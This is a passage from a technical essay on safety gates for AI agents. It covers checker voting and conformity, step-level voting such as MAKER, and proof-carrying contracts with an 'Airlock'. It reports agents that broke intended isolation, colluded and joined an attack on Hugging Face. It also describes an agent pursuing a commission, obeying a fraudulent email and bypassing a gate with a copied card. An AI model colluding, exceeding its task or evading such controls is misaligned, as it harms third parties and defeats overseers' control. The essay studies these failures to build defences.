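| Majority vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| All agents read all answers, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| A central agent combines the answers, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Voting without discussion scored higher than discussion for both models, and longer discussions generally did worse than short ones. For Qwen, however, the whole difference comes from one set of arithmetic problems. Without them, the best form of discussion scores 73.4% and the plain vote 73.2%, while for Llama the vote still leads by about two points.

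Discussion made the Qwen agents much less accurate on the arithmetic set. At first, a majority of the agents had the right answer on 99% of the problems. After five rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers, a majority had the right answer on only 67%.

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a simple model of belief. Suppose an agent gives the correct answer a weight a out of a total weight S, so its belief in that answer is p = a/S. It reads d answers, of which c are correct, and adds one unit of weight for each:

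new belief = (a + c) / (S + d)

If each of the d answers is correct with probability p, the expected number of correct answers is dp. The expected new belief is then (Sp + dp)/(S + d), which equals p. Discussion raises or lowers individual agents' beliefs but doesn't change them on average, which makes the process a martingale.

In the model, agents are assumed to count answers and ignore arguments. But an agent that reads "the file is two years old" and checks the date learns more than that another agent disagrees. Choi and colleagues found that discussion did improve when they changed the process to give correct answers more influence than wrong ones. This requires some way to tell correct answers from wrong ones, which a gate may have if the disagreement concerns a fact that a program can look up.

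*Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared ways of ending a discussion and suggests that the best choice also depends on the type of task. Requiring consensus improved results by 2.8% on knowledge tasks, while voting improved them by 13.2% on reasoning tasks. Judging a request usually requires both knowledge of the system and reasoning about consequences, so this result doesn't show whether a gate should use consensus or voting.

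### Conformity and the unanimous gate

Discussion makes agents' answers more alike, which can greatly increase tail risk without changing average accuracy. Suppose two checkers each err independently on 4% of dangerous requests, so both err on 0.16%. If they confer and one, chosen at random, always adopts the other's answer, each still errs on 4%, but they now err on the same 4%, making joint errors 25 times as frequent.

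In the running case, three checkers that must all approve let through 1.007 dangerous requests a year. If they first discuss each request until the minority gives in, the gate works as a 2-of-3 rule and lets through 1.47. If they all follow whichever checker speaks first, it works as a single checker and lets through five. The operator would see unanimous approvals in all three cases.

Evidence on how readily language models give in is less clear. He and colleagues, whose debate experiment appeared in the previous section, cite an earlier study in which weak models corrected only 3.6% of their biased positions during debate. They take this as a sign of conformity, but models that kept their first answers regardless of the debate could produce the same number. Their own design guards against both possibilities by having the agents answer alone before any discussion and afterwards state whether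 they changed their position and why. They also stopped the debate after two rounds, partly because longer debates might remove the disagreement that their classifier needs.

A gate can apply the same precaution more strictly by recording each checker's vote separately before any of them confer. If all checkers must approve, any refusal in that first vote already blocks the request. Discussion could then reduce false approvals only by turning a unanimous approval into a refusal, for instance when two checkers each hold half of the evidence of danger. It can more easily reduce the 58,800 false refusals a year that the three-checker rule produces. A refusal can safely lapse only if a program confirms the fact that answers the objection, such as the date of the last write to the disk, and not merely because the refusing checker has become convinced.

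### How errors spread through hubs and peers

Which agents talk to each other also affects how far a mistake spreads. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of practical tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software engineering. The study tested 260 combinations in all, using models from three companies and giving each arrangement the same tools and computing budget.

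Errors in the agents' working records grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked in isolation and 4.4 in teams with a central coordinator. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the coordinator, which checks work before combining it. A program merged the isolated agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the 17.2 figure is not evidence against separate votes. It also cannot describe how often final results are wrong on hard tasks, because if a single agent fails on 10% of tasks, no team can fail 17 times as often.

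Task results varied more with the type of work than with the number of agents. A coordinated team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which can be split into parts that agents work on separately. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. A statistical model fitted to all the results explained only about 37% of the variation, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing.

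*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) cites other experiments that broadly favour oversight. In one, teams with a hierarchy withstood faulty agents better than teams of equals in open discussion. In another, moderately sparse communication worked best because it slowed the spread of errors while letting useful information through.

A hub can also spread errors faster. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) followed an error through several layouts and fitted an epidemic-style model to its spread. The fitted rate of spread was 0.67 through a central hub and 0.37 among peers, though the error eventually reached 100% of agents with a hub and 98% without one. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, five rounds of discussion through a central agent left the team less accurate than one agent working alone, with both of the models they tested.

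These results probably differ because only some of the hubs check what passes through them. A coordinator that tests claims can stop a mistake before it reaches the other agents, whereas one that only summarises passes the mistake to all of them at once. Suppose an orchestrating agent in the running case writes the summary that all checkers read, and this summary hides the danger in another 1% of dangerous requests. The number of dangerous requests that no panel can stop then doubles from one a year to two. Checkers should therefore read the request and the underlying evidence directly, even if a coordinator also gives them a summary.

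### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Separate votes protect a gate only if the checkers really are separate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

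An operator would have been badly wrong to treat those 1,200 agents as independent risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that among 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. They recognised that the attack lay outside their task, but believed it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least 480 agents therefore joined, whereas a Byzantine procedure with 1,200 participants tolerates at most 399 faulty ones.

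The case doesn't show how often checkers would collude. These agents were taking a test, not judging requests, and the 1,200 were only those that had made contact, out of tens of thousands launched. But it does show that agents designed to be isolated may not stay isolated, and that this can happen to hundreds of them at once. A co-failure rate measured with the checkers apart would miss any errors caused by contact between them. Operators should test whether their checkers can reach one another through shared tools or storage, and count joint errors with the whole panel running as it would in production.

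## Voting on each small step of a long task

The votes described so far decide whether a single request may go ahead. The case for voting is stronger within a long task, where one mistake among many small steps can spoil the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts, and 1,000 steps in about 0.004%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes MAKER, a system built to prevent such slips. MAKER cuts a task into single steps and gives each agent one step, with only the information that step needs. It samples answers to each step until one has k more votes than any other, then starts the next step from that answer.

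### The chance that the leading answer is right

Suppose a step has one right answer and one wrong one, and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. Voting stops when either answer leads by k votes.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins despite w wrong votes. It contains w + k right votes, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Turning every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa produces a mirror sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. The winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Since w has dropped out, this ratio holds for every such pair, and therefore also for the total chances of a right and a wrong result. One answer eventually gets its lead, so those two chances add up to 1, which gives

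P(the step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues assume two possible answers because that is the worst case. If the wrong votes are split among several answers, each wrong answer is less likely to build up a lead.

The table applies the formula to a task of one million steps with p = 0.99. In the last column, the samples share a wrong answer on one step in 100,000.

| Lead required | Average samples per step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no wrong step | Expected wrong steps with shared errors |
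|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | practically 0 | 10,010 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 102 | practically 0 | 112 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1.03 | 36% | 11.03 |
| 4 | 4.08 | 0.01 | 99% | 10.01 |
| 5 | 5.10 | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 10.0001 |

If samples are independent, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes wrong steps about 99 times rarer and takes about one more sample per step. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A billion-step task would need a lead of five votes for a 90% chance of no errors.

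The steps have to be small to keep the amount of computation manageable. If an agent carries out m steps before each vote, its vote is right only if all m answers are right. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, this multiplies the computation the task needs for a given lead by 1/p^(m − 1). At p = 0.99, that factor is 2.7 for chains of 100 steps and about 23,000 for chains of 1,000.

### When samples share a wrong answer

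The last column adds the common-shock model. About ten steps go wrong however large the lead is, and the chance of finishing without an error is about one in 22,000. For a 99% chance of success, shared errors would have to occur on fewer than one step in 100 million, and no affordable test could confirm a rate that low.

An error can be just as harmful when only some of the samples share it. If 60% of samples give the same wrong answer on one unusual step, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the wrong answer 77% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten votes raises that to 98%.

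The lead rule could also decide whether to approve a request. In the running case, if voting continues until either approvals or refusals lead by three, the gate lets through 1.007 dangerous requests a year, the same as under the 3-of-3 rule. But it blocks only 8 or 9 harmless requests instead of 58,800, because a single mistaken refusal leads to more votes instead of a block. The average harmless request takes 3.1 votes. About 6% need five or more, so the operator needs extra checkers whose mistakes are also independent. If every checker refuses the same 1% of harmless requests, the lead rule blocks about 10,000 a year, only slightly fewer than the 11,000 blocked under the 4-of-5 rule.

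### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and each move depends on the position left by the previous one.

Each agent received the previous move, the current position and the method for solving the puzzle. If the previous move was of the smallest disk, the agent had to make the only legal move of another disk. Otherwise, it had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. It answered with its move and the resulting position.

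The researchers first measured the error rates of several models on random samples of steps. This was easy because the method determines the right answer to each step. They then calculated what each model would cost for a 95% chance of a perfect run. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes per step but would have cost much more. In two separate runs of GPT-4.1 mini on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times.

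MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or did not follow the required format. It drew a new answer before counting the vote. Long answers were often a sign of confusion. One agent treated a disk as free to move although the smallest disk lay on top of it, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with on the order of 0.1% for shorter ones.

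The system solved the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes about a million moves, without a single wrong move. Nearly all the model calls went to the first three votes on each step, so the run took a little over three million calls. Adding disks makes the puzzle longer, but in the researchers' preliminary tests the error rate per step stayed about the same.

The run still showed signs of shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The researchers counted many more such steps when they allowed long answers and had a program repair badly formatted ones. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers instead reduced the number of these steps, which mattered more than the small effect on the average error rate.

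Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. Two wrong answers competed with the right one, and the published samples of both contain the same illegal move, because the agent mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. They counted as different answers only because they recorded the resulting position differently. If the vote had been on the move alone, their votes would have been combined, bringing the wrong move closer to winning.

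A perfect run of this length is good evidence that shared errors were rare on this task. If the steps were independent, the vote's failure rate was probably below 3.5 per million steps (by the Clopper–Pearson method). That is lower than the one in 100,000 assumed above, but it applies only to this puzzle, where all the steps are alike and the instructions determine every move. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle without mistakes, and where such a program exists, an operator should use it instead of a vote.

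### The calculated reliability of the Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues at Lyzr, an AI vendor, make a similar claim for business tasks in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). Their system also divides tasks into small actions. Five agents, which can run on cheap models from different companies, each give an answer for every action. A program groups answers that mean the same thing and picks the largest group. If the vote is contested, the system adds up to eight more agents. For tasks involving invoices, support tickets and contracts, the paper reports 3.4 wrong actions per million, exactly the limit in the Six Sigma standard for manufacturing.

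Patel and colleagues calculated that number from the binomial formula for 13 independent agents, each wrong 5% of the time, rather than by counting errors. They do not report a number of test cases, and demonstrating such a low rate directly would require testing the system on more than a million actions with known answers and finding no errors.

The calculation also has mistakes. The binomial formula gives 1.0 wrong action per million for 13 agents, not 3.4. The system also starts with five agents and stops once 60% of them agree. Under the paper's assumptions, at least four of those five agree on a wrong answer in 30 actions per million. The later agents never vote on those actions, so the system could not get its error rate as low as 3.4 per million.

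The results that Patel and colleagues present as observations are more modest. Between 8% and 14% of votes were contested, depending on the type of task. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for repeated samples from one model, 0.18 with more randomness in the answers and about 0.08 between model families. Even 0.08 is far too high for the headline claim. The paper's own formula for correlated errors is

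P(the vote is wrong) = (1 − ρ) × P(wrong if independent) + ρ × p

where p is here the error rate of one agent. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the vote is wrong about 4,000 times per million. This would still be twelve times better than one agent, but more than a thousand times worse than 3.4.

Patel and colleagues conclude that their system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but their expression for the maximum correlation gives 1 minus the true maximum. Solving the formula correctly for 13 agents gives a limit of about 0.00005.

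They also report that in testing, voting failed only on tasks that were ambiguous or required knowledge none of the agents had. Those are shared failures, which the calculation leaves out. If the true failure rate were 3.4 per million, a test of ordinary size would have found few or no failures.

### Steps that depend on one another

Step-level voting suits tasks that someone already knows how to divide, where an agent can judge each step in isolation and most errors are random slips. Copying figures between forms or applying a fixed rule to each record in a long list might qualify. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, describes the system's strength as flawless execution of a known plan.

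Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at tasks that don't come already divided into steps. Agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, and other agents voted on the proposals and the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But unlike a project such as moving a company's databases, multiplication can be split up in well-known ways, and anyone can check the answer.

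In such projects, each step can look right on its own but conflict with another. Suppose one agent archives the records of customers who have placed no order for a year, and another deletes the records of customers who have not logged in for a year. Both use a reasonable definition of "inactive", and voters would probably approve either step unanimously. But if a customer has ordered within the year without logging in, the second agent deletes records that the first never archived.

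Designers of LLM-agent workflows usually assume that each subtask's output is reliable and that an agent with the results it directly depends on can ignore the other subtasks. Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* that this often fails in practice because nobody has the true answers while the work is going on, so agents build on inconsistent results.

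The proposed remedy, SeqCV, runs the subtasks one at a time and shows each agent all the results accepted so far. It checks short pieces of text as agents write them, and keeps a piece only if several different models consistently support it. Otherwise it discards the piece and divides the subtask further. SeqCV raised accuracy by up to 30% over existing agent systems. In the customer example, the deleting agent would see which records the archive contained. But the check relies on agreement between models, so a false claim that all the models support would pass and then influence every later step.

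Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly find that failures often come from misread tasks, mismatched formats and poor handovers between agents. In their system, VeriMAP, the planning agent also writes a test that each subtask must pass. A test could require that every record on the deletion list already exist in the archive. These tests catch mismatches the planner thought of, but a planner that misunderstands the task will write tests with the same misunderstanding.

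*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* describes the problem mathematically for agents that estimate probabilities. One agent might put the chance that a disk is in use at 70%, while another puts the chance that it is unused at 60%. Each estimate is possible, but they add up to more than 100%. When each part of a system's output comes from a single component, consistent parts guarantee a consistent whole only if no constraint links the parts. Voting on each estimate does not enforce such a constraint, so a separate check has to compare the estimates.

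### A wrong plan carried out perfectly

The worst outcomes may not involve any execution errors. Suppose the plan is to retire every disk that an out-of-date inventory lists as unused. For each disk, an agent has to disconnect it, check its serial number against the list and erase it. Every step is easy, and the agents vote unanimously and correctly on what the plan requires. But one of the listed disks holds the only copy of the customer records, and the system erases it.

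Better execution can even make this outcome more likely. If the plan has 100 steps and any slip would stop it, an agent that is 99% reliable on each step completes the plan 37% of the time. Voting on each step with a required lead of three raises that to 99.99%. Slips are a poor safeguard because they can cause catastrophes themselves, such as erasing the wrong disk, but voting protects only against departures from the plan.

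Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps improve safety because an agent with a narrow task needs little access, is easier to audit and has less opportunity to collude with others, and because small models may be less prone to dangerous behaviour. These benefits are plausible, but the puzzle experiment did not test them. However, an agent that sees only a serial number and an instruction to erase cannot notice that the inventory is two years old.

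An operator who uses step-level voting therefore needs a separate gate to check the whole plan before the first irreversible step. Its checkers should see the purpose of the task, the evidence behind the plan and the combined effect of all the steps. They should check the plan again if the situation changes during the work, because a plan that was safe at the start may no longer be safe.

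## Requiring a machine-checked proof before an action

Every gate described so far opens when enough agents believe that a request or plan is safe. A gate that requires a formal proof opens only if the proof is valid, regardless of what the agents believe.

### Who finds the proof and who checks it

Necula's proof-carrying code of 1997 is a method for safely running programs from untrusted sources. The producer sends a program with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the producer or know how the producer found the proof.

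Finding a proof can take a long search. Checking one is much easier, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The checker can therefore be a small program that people examine once and then rely on. The search can use any method, including a language model that is usually wrong, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

The validity of a proof, unlike the result of a vote, does not depend on what anyone believes. If a thousand agents believe that 1,450 + 600 is less than 2,000, they may all approve a payment that relies on this claim, but none of them can write a valid proof of it.

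Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip and obtain a visa. Their contract lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. An email that claims to come from the visa office asks for the passport at a different address, and the agent believes it. The gate blocks the message without having to detect the fraud, because the agent cannot prove that the address is on the approved list. Five checkers reading the same email might all have believed it, and then even a rule requiring a unanimous vote would have let the agent send the passport.

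A mistake that the agents share can still prevent them from finding a proof that exists, which blocks a harmless request. The mistake can also be in the specification or records that the proof assumes are correct, and checking the proof's steps will not reveal it.

### From a contract to a proof obligation

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a program called the Airlock stands between the agent and its tools. It holds the passwords and payment credentials, and the agent can act only by sending it requests.

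Before the agent starts, people must write a contract and a model of each tool. The contract represents the situation as a state s, which records facts such as the money committed and the documents sent. A constraint C(s) specifies which states the parties permit, and a function View(s) determines which part of the state the agent can see.

The model of a tool is a relation D(i, s, s′), which holds if a call with input i, starting in state s, could pass through state s′. The model has to cover states produced by half-finished operations, errors and timeouts, and by changes that other people make during the call, such as a hotel cancelling a room. It may include states that never occur, but it must include every state that can.

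The Airlock uses the contract and the models to work out what the agent has to prove. A call is admissible in state s if it meets two conditions:

- At least one state s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′).
- Every state s′ that satisfies D(i, s, s′) also satisfies C(s′).

The second condition is the safety requirement. The first is needed because, if the model did not cover a call, there would be no states s′ to check and the second condition would hold automatically.

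The agent sees only a view v, and several states may look the same to it. It therefore has to prove that the call is admissible in all of them:

Obligation(i, v): for every active state s, if View(s) = v and C(s) holds, then the call with input i is admissible in s

The agent sends a proof with its call. The Airlock derives the statement that must be proved and checks the proof against it. If the agent could also supply the statement, it could choose one that is easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents did this to a proof-submission system by changing the notation.

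If the proof is valid, the Airlock runs that exact call once. Otherwise it runs nothing and returns an error message, and the agent can repair the proof or try a different action. Between calls, the Airlock regularly runs its own control step, which waits, corrects the situation or ends the contract if waiting might break the constraint.

### A payment with an unknown fee

The travel contract limits the family's total commitments to 2,000 euros, fees included. Suppose the agent has already committed 1,450 euros and wants to book a room priced at 480. The hotel may add a fee that the agent will not see until the charge arrives.

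If the model of the payment tool allowed a fee of any size, the agent could never prove a payment safe, because some modelled outcome would always exceed the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this with payment instructions that have a spending limit, such as single-use virtual cards. The call pay(m, q) lets merchant m charge up to q euros, including fees. Before asking the payment provider to issue the card, the Airlock enters q in a ledger. Let b(s) be the sum of all limits in the ledger. The constraint is then

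C(s): b(s) ≤ 2,000

The model of the payment tool allows only two results. Either the ledger stays as it was or it gains the new entry:

b(s′) = b(s) or b(s′) = b(s) + q

The first result satisfies the constraint because the starting state did. Only the second needs a proof. Since the agent can see the ledger total, its obligation reduces to

1,450 + q ≤ 2,000

The agent might try either of two calls:

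- For pay(hotel, 550), the total would be exactly 2,000. The statement is true, standard software can prove it automatically, and the Airlock issues the card.
- For pay(hotel, 600), the total would be 2,050. The statement is false, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses.

If the fee on the accepted call is 30 euros, the hotel charges 510. If it is 90 euros, the provider declines the charge of 570 because it exceeds the card's limit. The family then has no room but is still within budget. The agent does not have to predict the fee in either case.

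This protection also blocks some harmless requests. The ledger counts limits instead of charges, and because a late charge might still arrive, the Airlock never lowers an entry. After a charge of 510 euros against a limit of 550, the other 40 euros remain reserved. The Airlock would then refuse a 40-euro train ticket, although the family has spent at most 1,960 euros.

Uncertainty has the same effect. If the agent could see only that the ledger total was between 1,400 and 1,500 euros, it would have to prove the payment safe for a total of 1,500, and the 550-euro call would fail. If the provider let charges exceed a card's limit by up to 20 euros, the ledger entry would have to be 570, and the call would also fail.

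### The guarantee and its seven assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, if seven assumptions are true, the safety condition the parties specified holds in the real world at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, even while a call is half finished. The result holds for any agent, including a malicious one, and for any sequence of requests and attempted proofs.

| Assumption | What it requires | In the payment example |
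|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only proofs of true statements | It never accepts a proof that 1,450 + 600 ≤ 2,000 |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that the real tool can reach | A call for 550 euros never adds more than 550 to the ledger |
| Start and control | The control step starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between calls | The ledger starts empty and does not grow while the Airlock waits |
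| Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its procedure and runs exactly the call that the proof covers | It does not check a call for 550 euros and then run one for 600 |
| Fidelity | The recorded state remains a correct description of the world | Every charge falls under a ledger entry and stays within its limit |
| Adequacy | A permitted state that correctly describes the world implies the specified safety condition | If the limits add up to at most 2,000, so do the charges |
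| Isolation | The agent can affect the protected system only through the Airlock | The agent has no card of its own |

The proof is by induction on the contract's operations. The contract starts in a permitted state. If a call starts in a permitted state, its accepted proof establishes that every state in the tool's model is also permitted. By coverage, the real tool reaches only those states, so the next operation also starts in a permitted state.

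The first four assumptions are enough to keep the recorded state within the constraint. Fidelity and adequacy extend this result from the records to the world. Isolation lets the operator change the agent without having to re-establish the other assumptions. None of the seven requires the agent to be honest or competent, whereas a vote depends on the judgment of the voting agents.

Isolation can fail, as it did for the OpenAI agents that found a way to communicate in July 2026. Suppose the travel agent has copied the family's card number and pays a merchant directly. Money leaves the account but the ledger does not change, so fidelity no longer holds. If the operator extended the models to cover anything the agent might do with the card, and a direct payment could break the budget during any call, the agent could never prove a call safe and the Airlock would refuse every call.

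Even with this guarantee, the agent may get nothing done, because the Airlock may reject every request or the hotel may never answer. If the contract has a deadline, though, the Airlock starts either the agreed settlement or the termination procedure by then.

### What exists so far

Ciliberto and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and published them with an implementation. A computer has therefore checked that the guarantee follows from the assumptions. Lean cannot check whether a payment provider respects its card limits, so evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

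The researchers left the evaluation of practical use to later work. They describe a session in which the travel agent tries to book a hotel that pays it a commission, falls for the fraudulent email and tries to claim its fee before the visa has arrived. The Airlock blocks all three attempts. The session is an illustration with schematic proofs, so it explains the design but is not evidence that real agents can find the proofs they need. An evaluation would have to measure how often agents find proofs in time and how much useful work they complete.

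The framework also covers only one agent under one contract, and the researchers have left agents with shared resources to a second paper. Giving each of 50 agents its own Airlock and ledger would not keep them within a joint budget. If every ledger allowed 2,000 euros, the fleet could spend 100,000 euros. The operator would have to divide the budget in advance or extend the framework to a shared ledger.

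### Permission rules, certificates and execution records

Three other mechanisms offer similar assurances, and two of them are also called proofs. They rule out different things, even when all their assumptions hold.

| Mechanism | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying contract | Calls with any modelled outcome that breaks the constraint | Whether the models and the constraint are right |
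| Permission policy | Calls that the rules forbid | Whether permitted calls have safe consequences |
| Cryptographic certificate | Calls without evidence that they meet a stated condition | Whether the condition is the right one |
| Execution record | Undetected departures from the approved procedure | Whether the approval was wise |

A permission policy is a fixed set of rules that a program applies to each call. For the travel budget, a rule might limit each of three hotel nights to 600 euros, so the total could never exceed 1,800. But the rule would block a first night at 900 euros, even if the next two cost 500 each and the total of 1,900 was within the budget. A proof-carrying contract would allow all three bookings.

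Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe gate working from the same models and view can accept a call that their proof obligation excludes. A safe fixed rule can therefore be no more permissive than the proof requirement. For some constraints, no program can decide every case, so any safe rule must refuse some calls that an agent could prove safe.

Requiring a proof helps less when the limit is simple. In the payment example, the agent only has to prove the result of one addition and one comparison. An ordinary program with the same ledger could do this arithmetic itself and accept exactly the same payments without a proof. It would be equally immune to a persuasive email. Proofs are worth requiring when checking a call takes reasoning that can't be reduced to a fixed rule, or when nobody can list the safe calls in advance.

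A cryptographic certificate shows that an action meets a condition without revealing all the data behind it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes translating the condition into a polynomial that equals zero if the condition is true and is positive if it is false. An equation t = u becomes (t − u)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if each of them is zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is zero.

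Suppose an agent may pay only payee 7 or payee 9, and only in euros, which have currency code 1. For payee p and currency c, the condition becomes

(p − 7)² × (p − 9)² + (c − 1)² = 0

A payment to payee 9 in euros gives 4 × 0 + 0 = 0, so it passes. A payment to payee 8 in euros gives 1 × 1 + 0 = 1, so it fails. The agent, or a separate program working for it, then produces a short cryptographic proof that it knows values for which the polynomial is zero. The gate can check the proof quickly without seeing the private values. For example, a customer's agent could prove that an account balance covers a purchase without disclosing the balance.

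When a condition involves a longer calculation, the supporting steps must also be present. In one of Gabbay's examples, an entry correctly gives 2² as 4 but fails because the entry for 2¹, on which it depends, is missing. Similarly, a harmless request gets no approval without a proof.

A certificate has a small chance of being wrong even if everyone follows the procedure, and it relies on the assumptions of the cryptographic system. It covers only the condition that somebody encoded, so a certificate that the payee is on the approved list does not establish what will happen to the account during the payment. Gabbay's design is still a proposal. The translation into a form that existing cryptographic systems can use efficiently is in progress, and the resources needed to produce the certificates have yet to be measured.

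The last mechanism proves that a system followed its procedure. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) divides an agent system into parts with separate powers. A planner proposes an action, and a gateway signs a decision to allow or deny it. Only a third component, the effector, holds the credentials to change anything, and before each change it must wait for a recorder to sign and store the event. Every stored event includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so if anyone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next.

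A validator then uses the record to check that the task had a valid authorisation, that each action stayed within its permitted scope and that denied requests had no effect. It also checks that the record is intact and matches the data needed to replay the run. If every check succeeds, the system issues a certificate, which can serve as permission for the next task. An agent permitted only to look up share prices could not place an order and still obtain a valid certificate.

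This would be useful for a voting panel because it can show that the vote took place and that nobody changed the result, but it does not show that the vote was right. If three checkers rely on a stale inventory and approve deleting a disk, the record will correctly show three approvals followed by an authorised deletion. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that when a contract authorises harmful actions, the record of the harm is still valid.

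Rhodes and Kang, of the company AlphaBitCore, built a prototype on one machine. It added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which was 66% of the time for the simplest task but only 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel tasks. They also injected attacks that bypassed the gateway or altered the record, with 10,000 trials of each kind, and the validator rejected every one. They note that the design makes these rejections inevitable, so the test confirms that the mechanism works as intended but does not measure its security against a capable attacker.

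### What a proof requirement costs

The first difficulty is writing the specification. Suppose the operator in the disk example wants a rule that no agent may delete the only copy of the customer records. Someone has to define what counts as a copy and decide how the system will check that one exists. The tool's model must also account for other people's actions. If another team's clean-up job can delete the second copy while the agent is deleting the first, no agent can prove the deletion safe until the operator restricts that job.

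Much of this work can be reused. Ciliberto and colleagues propose modules that package a tool with its model, its supporting proofs and the conditions under which they apply, so one payment module could serve many contracts with different budgets. They also suggest using language models to draft the formal clauses and look for cases that satisfy the wording but not the intention. People would still have to decide whether the clauses match what they meant.

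Some requirements, such as whether a hotel suits a family, are hard to define formally. For these, the contract can name an expert, such as a fixed language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its recorded verdict as the answer. The agent then has to prove that the hotel's recorded rating is at least 7 out of 10, and asking the expert again returns the same rating. But the proof shows only what rating the expert gave. If a misleading description leads to a wrong rating, the proof requirement is no better than a single checker on that point.

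The second difficulty is finding the proofs. Lean can prove routine arithmetic automatically, as in the payment example. Harder obligations need a specialised prover or a language model, and no general method can settle every statement that a contract might produce. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that language models are removing the labour of writing specifications and proofs by hand, which has historically been the obstacle to formal methods. They cite a 2026 project in which a language model helped develop a substantial proof that a compiler works correctly.

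That is encouraging, but a gate needs a new proof for every request it covers, not just one as a compiler does. The proof obligations also differ from the math problems many provers train on, because they involve hidden information and everything that might happen during a call. Operators should therefore measure a prover's success on their own requests before relying on it.

When an agent fails to find a proof, the gate refuses the action. A weak prover therefore cannot make the gate less safe, unlike weak voters in a majority vote, but it can make the gate much less useful. In the running case, each percentage point of harmless requests without a proof adds about 10,000 false refusals a year. If agents failed to prove 6% of harmless requests, there would be about as many false refusals as under the 3-of-3 voting rule.

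Delay can turn a provable request into an unprovable one. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract for cloud computing in which the Airlock always keeps enough money in reserve to shut down the running jobs. If b is the bill so far, r the highest rate at which it can grow and h the time a shutdown can take, the contract requires

b + r × h ≤ budget

For example, an agent might have a budget of 2,000 euros, a bill of 1,900, and running jobs that cost up to 6 euros a minute in total and take 5 minutes to shut down. It wants to start another job at 4 euros a minute. If it started the job immediately, it would need 1,900 + (6 + 4) × 5 = 1,950 euros to cover the bill and the shutdown, which is within the budget. But the bill may grow by 6 euros each minute while the agent looks for a proof. The amount needed could reach 1,998 euros after eight minutes and 2,004 after nine, which exceeds the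 budget.

The agent therefore has to state how many control steps its proof should remain valid for and prove the call safe for that whole period. With one step a minute, and ignoring the time the call itself takes, it can prove the request safe for up to eight steps. If finding and checking the proof takes longer than that, the Airlock refuses the job, even if it was within budget when the agent first asked. A faster prover or a larger safety margin in the budget reduces such refusals.

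## What a valid proof leaves unproved

A valid proof establishes one formal statement. Whether an agent's action is safe also depends on what that statement leaves out, how well it describes the tools and the world, and whether the software around the proof works. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides what users of such software must take on trust into models of its components, components that nobody has modelled, and the tools that check the proofs.

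### Where verified software still fails

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three server systems that came with machine-checked proofs. Each system stores copies of data on several machines and keeps them consistent with a protocol that is notoriously hard to implement. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and simulating faulty networks and disks.

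| Location | Bugs | Example |
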